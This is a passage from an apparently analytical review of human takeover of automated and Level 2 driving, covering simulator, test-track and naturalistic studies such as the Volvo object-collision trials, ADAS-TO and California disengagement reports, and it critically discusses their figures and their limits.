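A scripted expert never tires or looks away, and it can respond within the same simulation step. At 20 steps per second, a driver who needs 2.72 seconds responds 54 steps later. At 50 km/h the car travels 38 metres in that time, still controlled by software that has just signalled uncertainty. Filos and colleagues' results therefore show that good demonstrations at the right moment improve the software, but not that a driver could supply them in time. When Li and colleagues moved from an earlier method supervised by a trained program to one supervised by a person, they had to add a mechanism for delayed reactions.

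The people in these experiments also differed from typical supervisors. Peng and colleagues' participants were students aged 20 to 30 who had video game experience and had completed at least ten successful drives in each environment. Sessions lasted at most an hour and were followed by at least three hours of rest. Above all, the software was still learning to drive, and in the MetaDrive runs of HACO and PVP people drove for between a quarter and a half of the steps. They had little opportunity for the long, uneventful watching that makes people miss things.

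Even so, the software's behaviour affected how tiring it was to supervise. On a scale where 5 meant the least stress, participants gave PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. HACO explores by varying its commands at random, which makes the car jitter, and participants found it hard to react when the car suddenly headed for the roadside. Five people's ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that predictable automation is easier to supervise.

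As the software improves, the job becomes more like that of a Level 2 driver. Peng and colleagues derive a limit on unwanted actions during training that shows the consequences. On average, the share of steps with an unwanted action is at most

*κ* + *εψ*

where *κ* is the share of steps at which the software errs and the person lets it pass, *ψ* is the share during which the person drives, and *ε* is the person's own error rate. Suppose the software errs in 1 per cent of steps at first and the person misses a tenth of the errors, so that *κ* is 0.1 per cent. Later the software errs in only 0.1 per cent of steps, but the person has become inattentive and misses half of them. *κ* is then 0.05 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that driving can get safer while supervision gets much worse.

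The missed errors also affect what the software learns. Both methods treat the absence of a takeover as acceptance of the car's driving. With an inattentive supervisor, half of the remaining errors would enter the training data as acceptable driving. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the supervisor is attentive and always demonstrates good driving. That assumption is reasonable for an hour in a laboratory but not for a manufacturer that wants to learn from its customers' takeovers.

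Researchers could make scripted supervisors more realistic without recruiting hundreds of people. They could draw the delay from the skewed distribution of real takeover times, let the chance of missing an error rise during a long drive, and add the misjudged distances that Sun and colleagues modelled. A detector or training method would be worth testing with people if it still worked with this supervisor, and not only with a perfect one that no real driver could match.

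## Test-track and road experiments compared with simulators

A scripted supervisor can't be more realistic than the takeover times researchers give it, and nearly all of those times come from simulators. Drivers in a simulator know they can't be hurt, and the cabin often doesn't move. Experiments in real cars can show how much these differences matter, but they are expensive and far less common.

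### Staging a failure in a real car

On a closed test track, researchers can put a soft object in the lane and let the driver approach it at full speed. The driver feels a real car brake and turn. But there is little or no other traffic, and staff who can intervene usually ride along.

Some experiments need automation that doesn't exist yet, or that fails at an exact moment. Researchers then use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does some or all of the automation's work. That person may drive the whole car from the back seat or operate a single function, such as a warning that the driver believes is automatic. This lets researchers study Level 3 automation without building it. The method's weakness is that a human operator may drive more smoothly or less consistently than real software would.

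Researchers can also fit cameras and data loggers to production cars and record drives on public roads. The automation, traffic and danger are real, but researchers cannot put a broken-down car in front of an unsuspecting driver, so critical events are rare and no two drivers meet the same one. Road experiments with scripted takeover requests avoid this problem by using harmless situations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* describes the existing track and hidden-driver studies as small and scripted.

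### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automation or as test drivers. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural test track near Gothenburg. Special software steered the car and kept a constant gap behind a robot-controlled car, at up to 70 km/h and almost without error. Then the car in front swerved aside and revealed an object in the lane about 3 seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could also have seen the object briefly more than 10 seconds before they reached it. The oncoming lane was empty, so they only had to steer round the object.

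In the first experiment, 30 drivers learned that the car could manage the whole drive by itself but that they should supervise it. They kept their hands off the wheel and received no reminders. All of them looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least once, 11 for more than 8 seconds, and one for almost 40. One driver was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked automatically 2 seconds before impact, and only one driver had steered by then.

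In the other two experiments the car did not brake. Victor and colleagues also tried to help the drivers supervise better. A test leader in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a dashboard warning when the driver looked away for too long. In the third experiment, drivers also had half an hour of classroom training, where they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and shown what to do about them.

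| Preparation | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the object. With so few drivers, the underlying share could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent.

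When the researchers asked why, most of the drivers who had crashed said that they had trusted the car to deal with the object or had realised too late that it would not. One had been about to steer round the bag but expected the car to do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and those who avoided the object rated it at 3.8. Some drivers said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance steadily during the previous half hour.

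Mackworth's observers missed the signal, whereas most of these drivers saw the object and waited for the car to act. This behaviour fits the idea behind Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' model, in which drivers who expect the system to respond tolerate a more rapidly closing gap. A camera that checks where the driver is looking therefore can't establish that the driver is ready to intervene.

The second experiment also included an earlier failure. After 15 minutes, the car drifted into the other lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it stay there until it returned by itself. Five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later. The drift should have made drivers suspicious, but it evidently did not protect all of them, perhaps because the car had corrected its own mistake, or because drifting and failing to detect a bag seem like separate problems.

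We should be cautious about the figure of 28 per cent. No comparison group drove manually, so we don't know how many drivers would have hit the object without automation, although the number would probably have been small because they had 3 seconds and an empty lane. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do. Some of the drivers who crashed said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably have been harmless, and two had deliberately decided not to intervene, so these drivers might have acted on a public road.

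Inattention also contributed more to the crashes than the paper's emphasis on "eyes on threat" suggests. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed looked away in the last few seconds before reaching the object, compared with 7 per cent of the others. A later analysis of the same drives, cited in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Almost all of them were looking ahead in the last 2 seconds, but some may have been trying to understand a situation they had not followed.

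### Hands on the wheel

Regulators and manufacturers often require drivers to hold the wheel. To test whether this helps, Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each one first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked.

In the third experiment, half of the drivers had shown surprise by about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. Yet the median time at which they began to steer was only 1.31 seconds before reaching it among drivers required to hold the wheel, and 1.58 seconds among those who were not. There was thus no sign that the requirement led to earlier steering. Of all the drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel.

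The difference between trusting and distrusting drivers was much clearer. Drivers with low trust began to steer 1.91 seconds before the object and those with high trust 1.10 seconds, or 37 and 21 metres at 70 km/h. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed, but 21 of the 46 with high trust did. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who had just had to steer round a bag had good reason to say that the car could not have handled it, so the link may arise partly because the outcome affected the rating.

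Holding the wheel isn't enough to prevent every crash, since nine drivers crashed despite being required to do it. The crash figures don't rule out a benefit, however. By the usual statistical standards, a comparison of two groups of 30 drivers would reliably detect one only if it cut the share of crashes from 23 per cent to about 2. Holding the wheel may also help more with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel, and more of them managed to correct a silent drift out of the lane. A driver already holding the wheel also doesn't have to reach for it, which saves time when the car is about to cross a line.

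### Requests that come before the hazard

Drivers did much better when the car warned them. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second hidden-driver experiment on a track, this time with automation that allowed drivers to stop supervising. Each driver met a hazard after manual driving, after a short automated stretch and after a longer one of under 15 minutes. In the automated drives, the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took over and nobody hit anything. After both the short and the longer automated stretches, they responded and drove much as they did after manual driving.

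Simulator experiments such as the one by Gold and colleagues had led researchers to expect much sharper manoeuvres after a takeover than in manual driving. Pipkorn suspects that the track results differed more because of the timing of the takeover request than because of the change from simulator to track. Gold and colleagues' drivers heard the request when the crash appeared, so they had to regain control and work out an escape at the same time. Drivers on the track could regain control before they had to work out an escape.

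If Pipkorn is right, a few seconds help the driver more before a hazard becomes visible than after. But a car can provide those earlier seconds only if it has information about the hazard in advance, such as another vehicle's report of a breakdown.

The largest of these trials, *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study* (Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues, 2023), put 73 members of the public in the driver's seat of a converted Renault Zoe for 30 minutes on closed tracks near Brisbane. The car requested a takeover either once or five times in seven laps, plus once at the end, and pulled over safely if the driver did nothing. Most people chose not to use their phones and kept watching the car drive.

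The quickest drivers took over in just under 3 seconds, slower ones in 4 to 5, and the slowest in 6 to 7. In a few cases, drivers never responded, perhaps because they were curious to see what would happen. Those who took over steered less steadily in the first 5 seconds than later, but on average they stayed within the width of a lane.

These times are only roughly similar to those from simulators, though Rakotonirainy and colleagues call them close. Even their quickest drivers were slower than the pooled average of 2.72 seconds. But the requests were not urgent, and drivers most often took over by pressing the accelerator, which they would not do with a crash ahead. A fairer comparison is with Eriksson and Stanton's simulator drivers, who also faced no hazard and took up to 25.7 seconds.

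A follow-up experiment with the same car gave drivers a 30-minute video to watch on a tablet and questions to answer about it.

| Questions | Mean takeover time | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.88 s | 3.80 s | 19.37 s |
| 21 | 6.13 s | 4.98 s | 19.17 s |

Based on the first trial, Rakotonirainy and colleagues had suggested allowing at least 5 to 6 seconds, but only if drivers have no other task. With both groups combined, the mean takeover time was 5.53 seconds and the median 4.60. If the times follow the lognormal curve used earlier for the simulator data, about a third of these takeovers took longer than 6 seconds and about a tenth took longer than 10, though again the requests were not urgent.

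In another follow-up, the screen showed the quality of the car's satellite signal and warned that it was deteriorating before the takeover request came. Drivers with a conspicuous display took 5.06 seconds on average, and those with a discreet one took 4.97. The warning had no sound, so drivers busy with the tablet may not have noticed it.

### Half a second before the line

In all these experiments, researchers chose how much warning drivers would get. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, measured how much warning two Level 2 production cars gave. Two experienced drivers, who knew the procedure, took the cars into bends at 60 to 120 km/h and towards stationary targets, mostly at 60 km/h.

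At 120 km/h, both cars left their lane in a bend with a radius of 250 metres. One also left its lane in that bend at 90 km/h, and in a gentler bend at 120 km/h. Neither car ever issued a takeover request. Their lane-departure warnings came on average 0.56 seconds before one car reached the line and 0.47 seconds before the other did. The lane-keeping function switched off immediately whenever this warning appeared.

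No experiment in this area suggests that drivers can respond so quickly. Supervisors in the French simulator study took an average of 1.01 seconds to respond when given a takeover request, and the average across the pooled experiments was 2.72 seconds. The table shows how far each car would be over the line by then if it kept moving sideways at the speed it had during the warning.

| Driver responds after | Car that warned at 0.56 s | Car that warned at 0.47 s |
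|---|---|---|
| 1.01 s | 0.2 m over the line | 0.4 m over the line |
| 2.72 s | 0.8 m over the line | 1.7 m over the line |

The real distances would probably be larger, because the car has stopped steering while the road continues to bend. At Level 2, the driver should be watching and may see that the car is entering the bend too fast. The tests show that this supervision is the only protection here and that the warning comes too late to replace it.

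Neither car recognised an overturned car, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and one also failed to recognise an upright stationary car. Both detected a pedestrian standing along the road and sounded a warning, but neither slowed. Like the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study, a driver who has seen the car brake for one obstacle therefore has little basis for predicting what it will do at the next.

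Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over safely when the car should brake. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, adding the 2.72-second average from the literature to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when the test drivers stepped in after the car had missed an obstacle. The drivers had been told to wait in such cases until no more than 2 seconds remained, so the 1.40 seconds mainly reflects the test procedure.

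### Same numbers or same direction

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it produces the same numbers as the road. It has relative validity if effects go in the same direction, so that whatever delays drivers in the simulator also delays them on the road. Suppose drivers in a simulator need 2 seconds to take over without a secondary task and 3 seconds with one, while on the road they need 2.5 and 4 seconds. The simulator correctly shows that the task delays drivers, but an engineer who relied on its 3-second figure would give distracted drivers one second too little.

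Relative validity is easier to achieve because constant errors cancel out. If the simulator adds an error *b* to the true takeover time in each condition, the measured difference between conditions 1 and 2 is

measured difference = true difference + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

A simulator can correctly measure the difference between two conditions if its error is the same in both, however large. The comparison can be wrong if something missing from the simulator matters more in one condition than in the other. For example, when a real car drifts or fails to brake, the driver may feel that something is wrong before seeing it. This helps a supervisor who gets no warning more than one who does, so a simulator without motion may exaggerate how much a takeover request helps.

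A direct comparison would need the same hazard, the same timing and similar drivers in both settings. The experiments described here differ in all three, so the table can show only whether their results agree in direction.

| Result | Simulators, or mostly simulators | Real cars on a track |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a secondary task | Handheld device: 1.33 s slower | More questions to answer: 1.25 s slower |
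| Effect of practice | Second takeover 1 s faster than the first | More requests: faster by less than 1 s |
| Mean divided by median | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Reliance on the car | Later braking with adaptive cruise control | Later steering with high trust |
| Manoeuvre compared with manual driving | Two to three times as sharp | Similar |
| Mean takeover time | 2.72 s | 4.88 and 6.13 s with a video task |

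The simulator results agree in direction with the test-track and road results in the first four rows, although the agreement on practice may arise only because the Australian drivers who received more requests were more alert. The results differ in the last two rows, but in both cases the urgency or timing of the request differed too.

Other evidence suggests that drivers are faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real-car experiments can differ substantially from those in simulators. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported for four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers were probably mostly trained test drivers who were watching the road, whereas the Australians were members of the public with a tablet. Real-car averages therefore lie both well below and well above the simulator average, so no single factor can convert one into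 the other.

### Why the settings differ

The most obvious difference between simulators and real driving is danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites Himmels and colleagues (2024) as saying that both the risk and the behaviour of the automation differ between the two. People who can't be hurt may finish a sentence before looking up, or try a gap they would refuse on a motorway. Test tracks only partly solve this problem, as shown by the drivers who thought hitting the bag was harmless.

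The lack of motion in a simulator mainly affects how people brake and steer. A driver who cannot feel the deceleration can press the brake pedal harder than intended. A moving cabin imitates sustained braking by tilting forwards, but it would have to tilt by 34 degrees to reproduce the Volvo's deceleration of 5.5 m/s² in the first experiment. Simulators therefore usually reproduce only part of the force, so peak accelerations are less likely to carry over to the road than the time at which drivers first act.

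Simulator sickness causes participants to drop out, and some of those who stay may steer gently to avoid feeling worse. If more people drop out of the manual-driving group, which steers for the whole drive, the groups are no longer comparable, even if the researchers assigned them at random.

Short drives and frequent failures, as in the French experiment, probably do more than poor graphics to make results unrealistic, because drivers have no chance to learn to trust the car as Victor and colleagues' drivers did. But a simulator can also run for 30 minutes with one failure. The Australian prototype was a real car, but it produced unplanned takeovers when it lost its satellite signal or detected obstacles that were not there. Rakotonirainy and colleagues suspect that this reduced people's trust in it.

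Simulators are therefore a reasonable guide to relative effects, such as whether a tablet delays drivers or one warning works better than another, provided that motion and danger matter about equally in both conditions being compared. They are a poor guide to exactly how many seconds a car should give drivers to take over, and a worse one to the share of drivers who will crash. In the French simulator, about 30 per cent of unwarned takeovers ended in a collision, and on the Swedish track 28 per cent of drivers hit the object. The similarity of these figures does not establish absolute validity, because the French drivers had about a second longer, faced different hazards and had learned to expect trouble. If either experiment had given drivers one more second, its figure would probably have been quite different.

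## Records of takeovers in ordinary driving

Most takeovers outside experiments involve no hazard. Recordings of ordinary drives therefore show little about emergencies, but a good deal about when people intervene and what they do with their eyes and hands between takeovers.

### Sorting 16,446 takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, by Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou, presents ADAS-TO, a public dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover is recorded in a 20-second clip centred on the moment the automation switched off. The clip combines video of the road with records of the pedals, steering, the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

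The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Openpilot was driving the car in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. The researchers recorded some of the drives themselves around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers in the openpilot community recorded the others. People who run an enthusiasts' system and share their data may know the limits of automation better than most owners, or they may be more willing to test them, but the data can't show which. Some drivers also contributed far more clips than others.

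Wang and Zhou first sorted the clips by what the driver was doing. Software flagged probable turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers then checked the video.

| Situation | Clips |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| Changing lane | 2,581 |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 |

About 60 per cent of the takeovers therefore accompanied a turn, a stop or a lane change, so the number of takeovers is a very poor measure of the automation's errors. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers from the first row, including stops behind another vehicle but excluding roundabouts and lane shifts at roadworks. The sorting is not very precise. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, they agreed on 79.4 per cent, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,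 was only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The driver usually acts first

In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer while the automation was still on. In the usual experiment, by contrast, the car requests a takeover and the driver responds. Without a request, researchers cannot measure takeover time, because the recording does not show when the driver noticed a reason to act.

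The percentage is less striking than it sounds because the median interval between the driver's first action and the disengagement was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.2 metres. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the automation off, so the driver's action often comes first by design. In the remaining cases, the driver may have pressed a cancel button first, or the system may have switched itself off. Wang and Zhou caution that they cannot identify the cause of every disengagement.

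### When the time to collision recovers

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Much of this drop follows from how time to collision is calculated, so it does not by itself show that drivers made things worse.

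The earlier rule for braking towards a stationary obstacle also holds for a moving vehicle. The closing speed *c* takes the place of the car's own speed, and the relative deceleration *b* (the driver's deceleration minus that of the vehicle ahead) takes the place of the car's deceleration. With a gap *s*, the time to collision *s*/*c* changes at the rate *sb*/*c*² − 1, so it rises only when

*b* > *c*²/*s*

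With a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, the time to collision is 4 seconds and the threshold is 25/20 = 1.25 m/s². Half that deceleration, 0.625 m/s², is enough to avoid a collision. Between these two values, the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision is still falling. The table shows what happens if the relative deceleration stays constant.

| Relative deceleration | Time to collision | Smallest gap |
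|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | Falls to zero | Collision after 5.5 s |
| 0.7 m/s² | Falls to 2.5 s, then rises | 2.1 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | Falls to 3.9 s, then rises | 7.5 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | Rises at once | 13.8 m |

The threshold rises if braking is delayed. If the car keeps closing at 5 m/s for another second before the brakes take effect, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the driver has to brake at 1.67 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is also braking at 2 m/s², the driver has to match that as well, for a total of 3.67 m/s².

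The choice of events also raises the figure. Wang and Zhou selected takeovers in which the gap was still closing, so in most of them the time to collision was probably already falling and would have kept falling until the brakes took effect. In all 3,827 takeovers with usable measurements before and after the disengagement, the minimum time to collision was lower afterwards in 62.5 per cent. Most were also far from an emergency, with the median minimum falling from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds.

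Still, the danger can continue after a driver starts to brake. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou conclude that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger during this period. This seems right, because the driver may be braking too gently.

They also estimated how long it took for the conflict to end, either because the time to collision returned to its earlier level or because the car stopped closing. The median was 2.1 seconds, and about three quarters of conflicts ended within 5 seconds. The researchers saw only 1,021 of the 2,031 conflicts end, and the estimates assume that the 772 in which the recording lost the vehicle ahead would have ended much like the others. Of the 994 events in which the same vehicle stayed in view, 764 (77%) ended within 5 seconds. This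 is consistent with the estimate, although conflicts in which the vehicle stays in view may be easier.

A separate review covered 749 takeovers with unusually small safety margins, abrupt movements or strong reactions. In 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's data, appeared there late or did not match the data. Some of these may be silent failures on real roads, but the recordings can't show whether a sensor, the manufacturer's software or the recording itself was at fault. Another 122 of the 749 involved a sharp bend, the situation in which the two production cars on the test track left their lanes without a takeover request.

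### What a human driver would have done

Wang and Zhou then asked whether drivers take over when the automation brakes less than they would. They fitted an established car-following model to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle. In metres and seconds, it gives the driver's deceleration as

deceleration = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^(−0.22) × looming

where *v* is the car's speed and looming is *c*/*s*, with a delay of 0.34 seconds before a change in the gap has an effect. For the gap of 20 metres and closing speed of 5 m/s, the looming is 0.25 per second. The modelled driver then brakes at 4.5 m/s² when travelling at 90 km/h, but at only 2.3 m/s² at 36 km/h.

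The model predicted the gap to the vehicle ahead over the next 5 seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres when it was given that vehicle's actual movements and tested on drivers whose data it had not used. Another model, which does not treat looming as the central cue, had an error of 1.35 metres, so this accuracy is not evidence that drivers rely on looming.

The model was then applied to the seconds before a takeover. Suppose that one second ago the gap was 44 metres and the car was closing at 4 m/s. The automation has done nothing since, so the gap is now 40 metres and the looming is 0.100 per second. If the modelled driver would have braked a little, leaving a closing speed of 3.4 m/s and a gap of just over 40 metres, the looming would be 0.085, so the excess is 0.015 per second. This excess resembles the surprise term in the evidence-accumulation model described earlier, except that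 the comparison is with an average driver and not with what this driver expected.

In a sample of 1,887 episodes, 308 of which ended in disengagement, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher for each 0.01 of excess looming. For the car in the example, the odds would be about a third higher than with no excess.

Excess looming improved the prediction of disengagements only slightly. Adding it to a model that already included closing speed and looming raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment just before a disengagement than to a randomly chosen moment without one, and guessing scores 0.5. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the model with excess looming would rank nine more correctly. A more flexible model with a record of the car's recent motion did about as well without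 excess looming. The result is useful mainly for describing when drivers step in. It suggests that they tend to do so when the automation lets a gap close faster than they would, and not at some fixed distance.

### Where drivers look

ADAS-TO's camera faces forward, so the clips can't show whether drivers were watching the road. The project described in the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) also films the driver. It has followed people in production cars, either for a month in a car that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent them or for more than a year in their own. It records whole drives, so researchers can also study the long stretches in which nothing happens.

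*Visual attention and steering wheel control* used data from 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to test whether drivers pay less attention the longer Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, has been on. Much of the change came immediately after drivers switched it on, when glances downwards and at the centre screen increased by more than 18 per cent and the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 32 per cent. This looks more like drivers choosing to do something else than like fading vigilance, because Mackworth's observers lost accuracy gradually. Drivers may also switch Autopilot on because they want to do something else, in which case the automation is only part of the cause.

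*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* fits a statistical model to 290 non-emergency takeovers initiated by drivers. The model reproduces where the drivers looked and for how long. Researchers could use it to simulate glances for the scripted supervisors in CARLA, which otherwise never look away.

The MIT data also include cases where the car ended the automation. Fourteen people each spent a month driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system for mapped highways that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Over 5,514 miles (8,874 km) with the system on, it prompted them to resume control 265 times. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to start steering, and those with at least one hand on it took 1.8 seconds.

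The request also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Glances at the road fell from about 80 to 69 per cent of the total, while glances at the instruments rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Glances at the road took about 6 seconds to begin to recover. Drivers were presumably checking what had switched off. They had time to look because Super Cruise kept centring the car until they steered, and usually kept controlling the speed as well. If both functions failed, the same habit would be dangerous, since a car at 100 km/h covers 167 metres in 6 seconds.

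These studies cover many takeovers but few drivers. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes a set of 739 takeovers from the MIT data by only eight Cadillac drivers and eight Tesla drivers. One person's habits can account for dozens of these takeovers, so they provide much less information about drivers in general than takeovers by 739 different people would.

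### Learning what the alarm allows

Most Level 2 cars try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research organisation, worked with MIT to study how people respond to these reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

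The car estimated the driver's attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it first showed a message and a flashing light for up to about 15 seconds. It then added a tone, and finally sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers received 3,858 reminders, about one every 5 km with Autopilot on.

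| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent first stage | 793 | 1,104 |
| Reminders that went further | 38 | 9 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Adjusted for distance driven, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent, and the rate of reminders that escalated past the first stage fell by 64 per cent. Around first-stage reminders in week 4, drivers also spent a larger share of the time looking away from the road (up 9 percentage points) and with no hands on the wheel (up 33 points). They took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

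Mueller and colleagues take the drop in escalated reminders as evidence that safeguards can improve drivers' behaviour. This is partly justified, because very long lapses are the most dangerous, but the drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. Nobody drove without reminders for comparison, so the study can't show whether the reminders reduced inattention overall. The researchers also analysed only the seconds around each reminder.

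The reminders also relied on steering input, which was a poor measure of whether the driver had a hand on the wheel. In 52 per cent of first-stage cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it, and drivers ended 126 reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. While the first-stage message was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 per cent, because they looked at the screen. A reminder that comes just as the car ahead brakes could therefore make matters worse. Newer systems that track the eyes should avoid some of these errors, although most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had been looking ahead.

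One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten had none, so an average describes few of the drivers. A manufacturer might do better to find the few drivers who repeatedly ignore the road than to send more messages to everyone.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, found a similar change over time in another car, a Volvo S90 that 29 drivers used for four weeks. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to have both hands off the wheel or to handle a phone or another object when using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, than when driving manually. This behaviour became more common over time in two of the three groups of drivers and was already common in the third at the start.

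That third group had newer software, in which the warnings to put both hands back on the wheel grew more urgent in colour and sound. When introducing the system, the researchers had also stressed its benefits to this group, while the others heard more about its limits. With only nine people in the group, it is impossible to tell whether the software, the introduction or the individuals made the difference. All the drivers chose when to use the automation. If they mostly chose easy stretches, they might have picked up a phone there even without the automation.

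### Test drivers in California

California's disengagement reports, by contrast, cover prototypes designed to drive without supervision, with a company employee, the safety driver, ready to take over. Companies with a testing permit must report each year how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another safety concern. According to the California DMV (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, these cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

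*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that early reports also had to include how long the driver took to resume control. The 1,143 real-car takeovers mentioned earlier, for which Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, probably come from these reports. The four manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A simple average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the 1.14-second average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers. The slowest manufacturer therefore contributed at most about 14 per cent of the cases.

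These times are little evidence of how quickly ordinary owners would respond. A safety driver is paid to watch a prototype that may fail at any moment, whereas an owner has seen the car work for months. It is also unclear when the timing starts. According to *Self-Driving Cars Aren’t Ready Yet*, an article by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Google listed 341 disengagements in its first report, with an average response time of 0.84 seconds. In 69 of them the driver had decided to take over, and a driver who acts without a signal has no response time in the usual sense.

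The number of disengagements is also hard to interpret. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reported 2,578 disengagements at nine companies in 2016, and none of these disengagements led to an accident. The next table uses figures that Consumer Watchdog listed for seven of the companies.

| Company | Distance driven | Disengagements | Distance per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
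| Bosch | 1,578 km | 1,442 | 1.1 km |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,083 km | 336 | 3.2 km |
| Tesla | 885 km | 182 | 4.9 km |
| GM Cruise | 16,117 km | 284 | 57 km |
| Nissan | 6,597 km | 28 | 236 km |
| Ford | 950 km | 3 | 317 km |
| BMW | 1,027 km | 1 | 1,027 km |

Bosch, which accounts for over half of the year's total, reported a rate more than 900 times BMW's. But BMW's rate is based on one event in 1,027 km, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 180 km and one in 40,000 km. Companies also test on different roads and decide for themselves which interventions were necessary for safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will look worse than one that tells them to wait, although its testing is probably safer. The reports are more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for comparing companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's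 *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 to identify the limits of current systems.

### Interventions that never happened

A record of takeovers leaves out the occasions when the driver should have taken over and did not. Suppose a Level 2 system makes 1,000 errors that call for intervention. Drivers correct 900 of them, so supervision fails in the other 100, or 10 per cent. In 99 of these failures nobody reacts but the road happens to be clear, and the remaining one ends in a crash. A record of takeovers would contain the 900 corrections and crash statistics would contain the one crash, but the other 99 failures would appear in neither.

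Researchers need continuous recordings such as MIT's to find those 99, and they have to judge from the video when an intervention was necessary, without knowing whether one followed. This would be slow, but unlike any count of takeovers, it would measure how reliably people supervise.

Recordings also don't show why a driver acted. Someone who brakes behind a slowing lorry may have seen that the automation was braking too late, may dislike being close to lorries, or may be about to leave the motorway. Asking the driver straight afterwards would help, though people tend to justify an intervention they have just made.

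What would have happened without the takeover is even harder to establish. The automation might have braked half a second later and stopped comfortably. Anyone can run openpilot's software, so for the ADAS-TO clips in which it was driving, researchers could try to find out by rebuilding the scene in CARLA, leaving the automation on and seeing whether the car hits anything. Manufacturers' systems are closed, so only the manufacturers could do this for the other two thirds of the clips.

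## Crash investigations and the rules on handover

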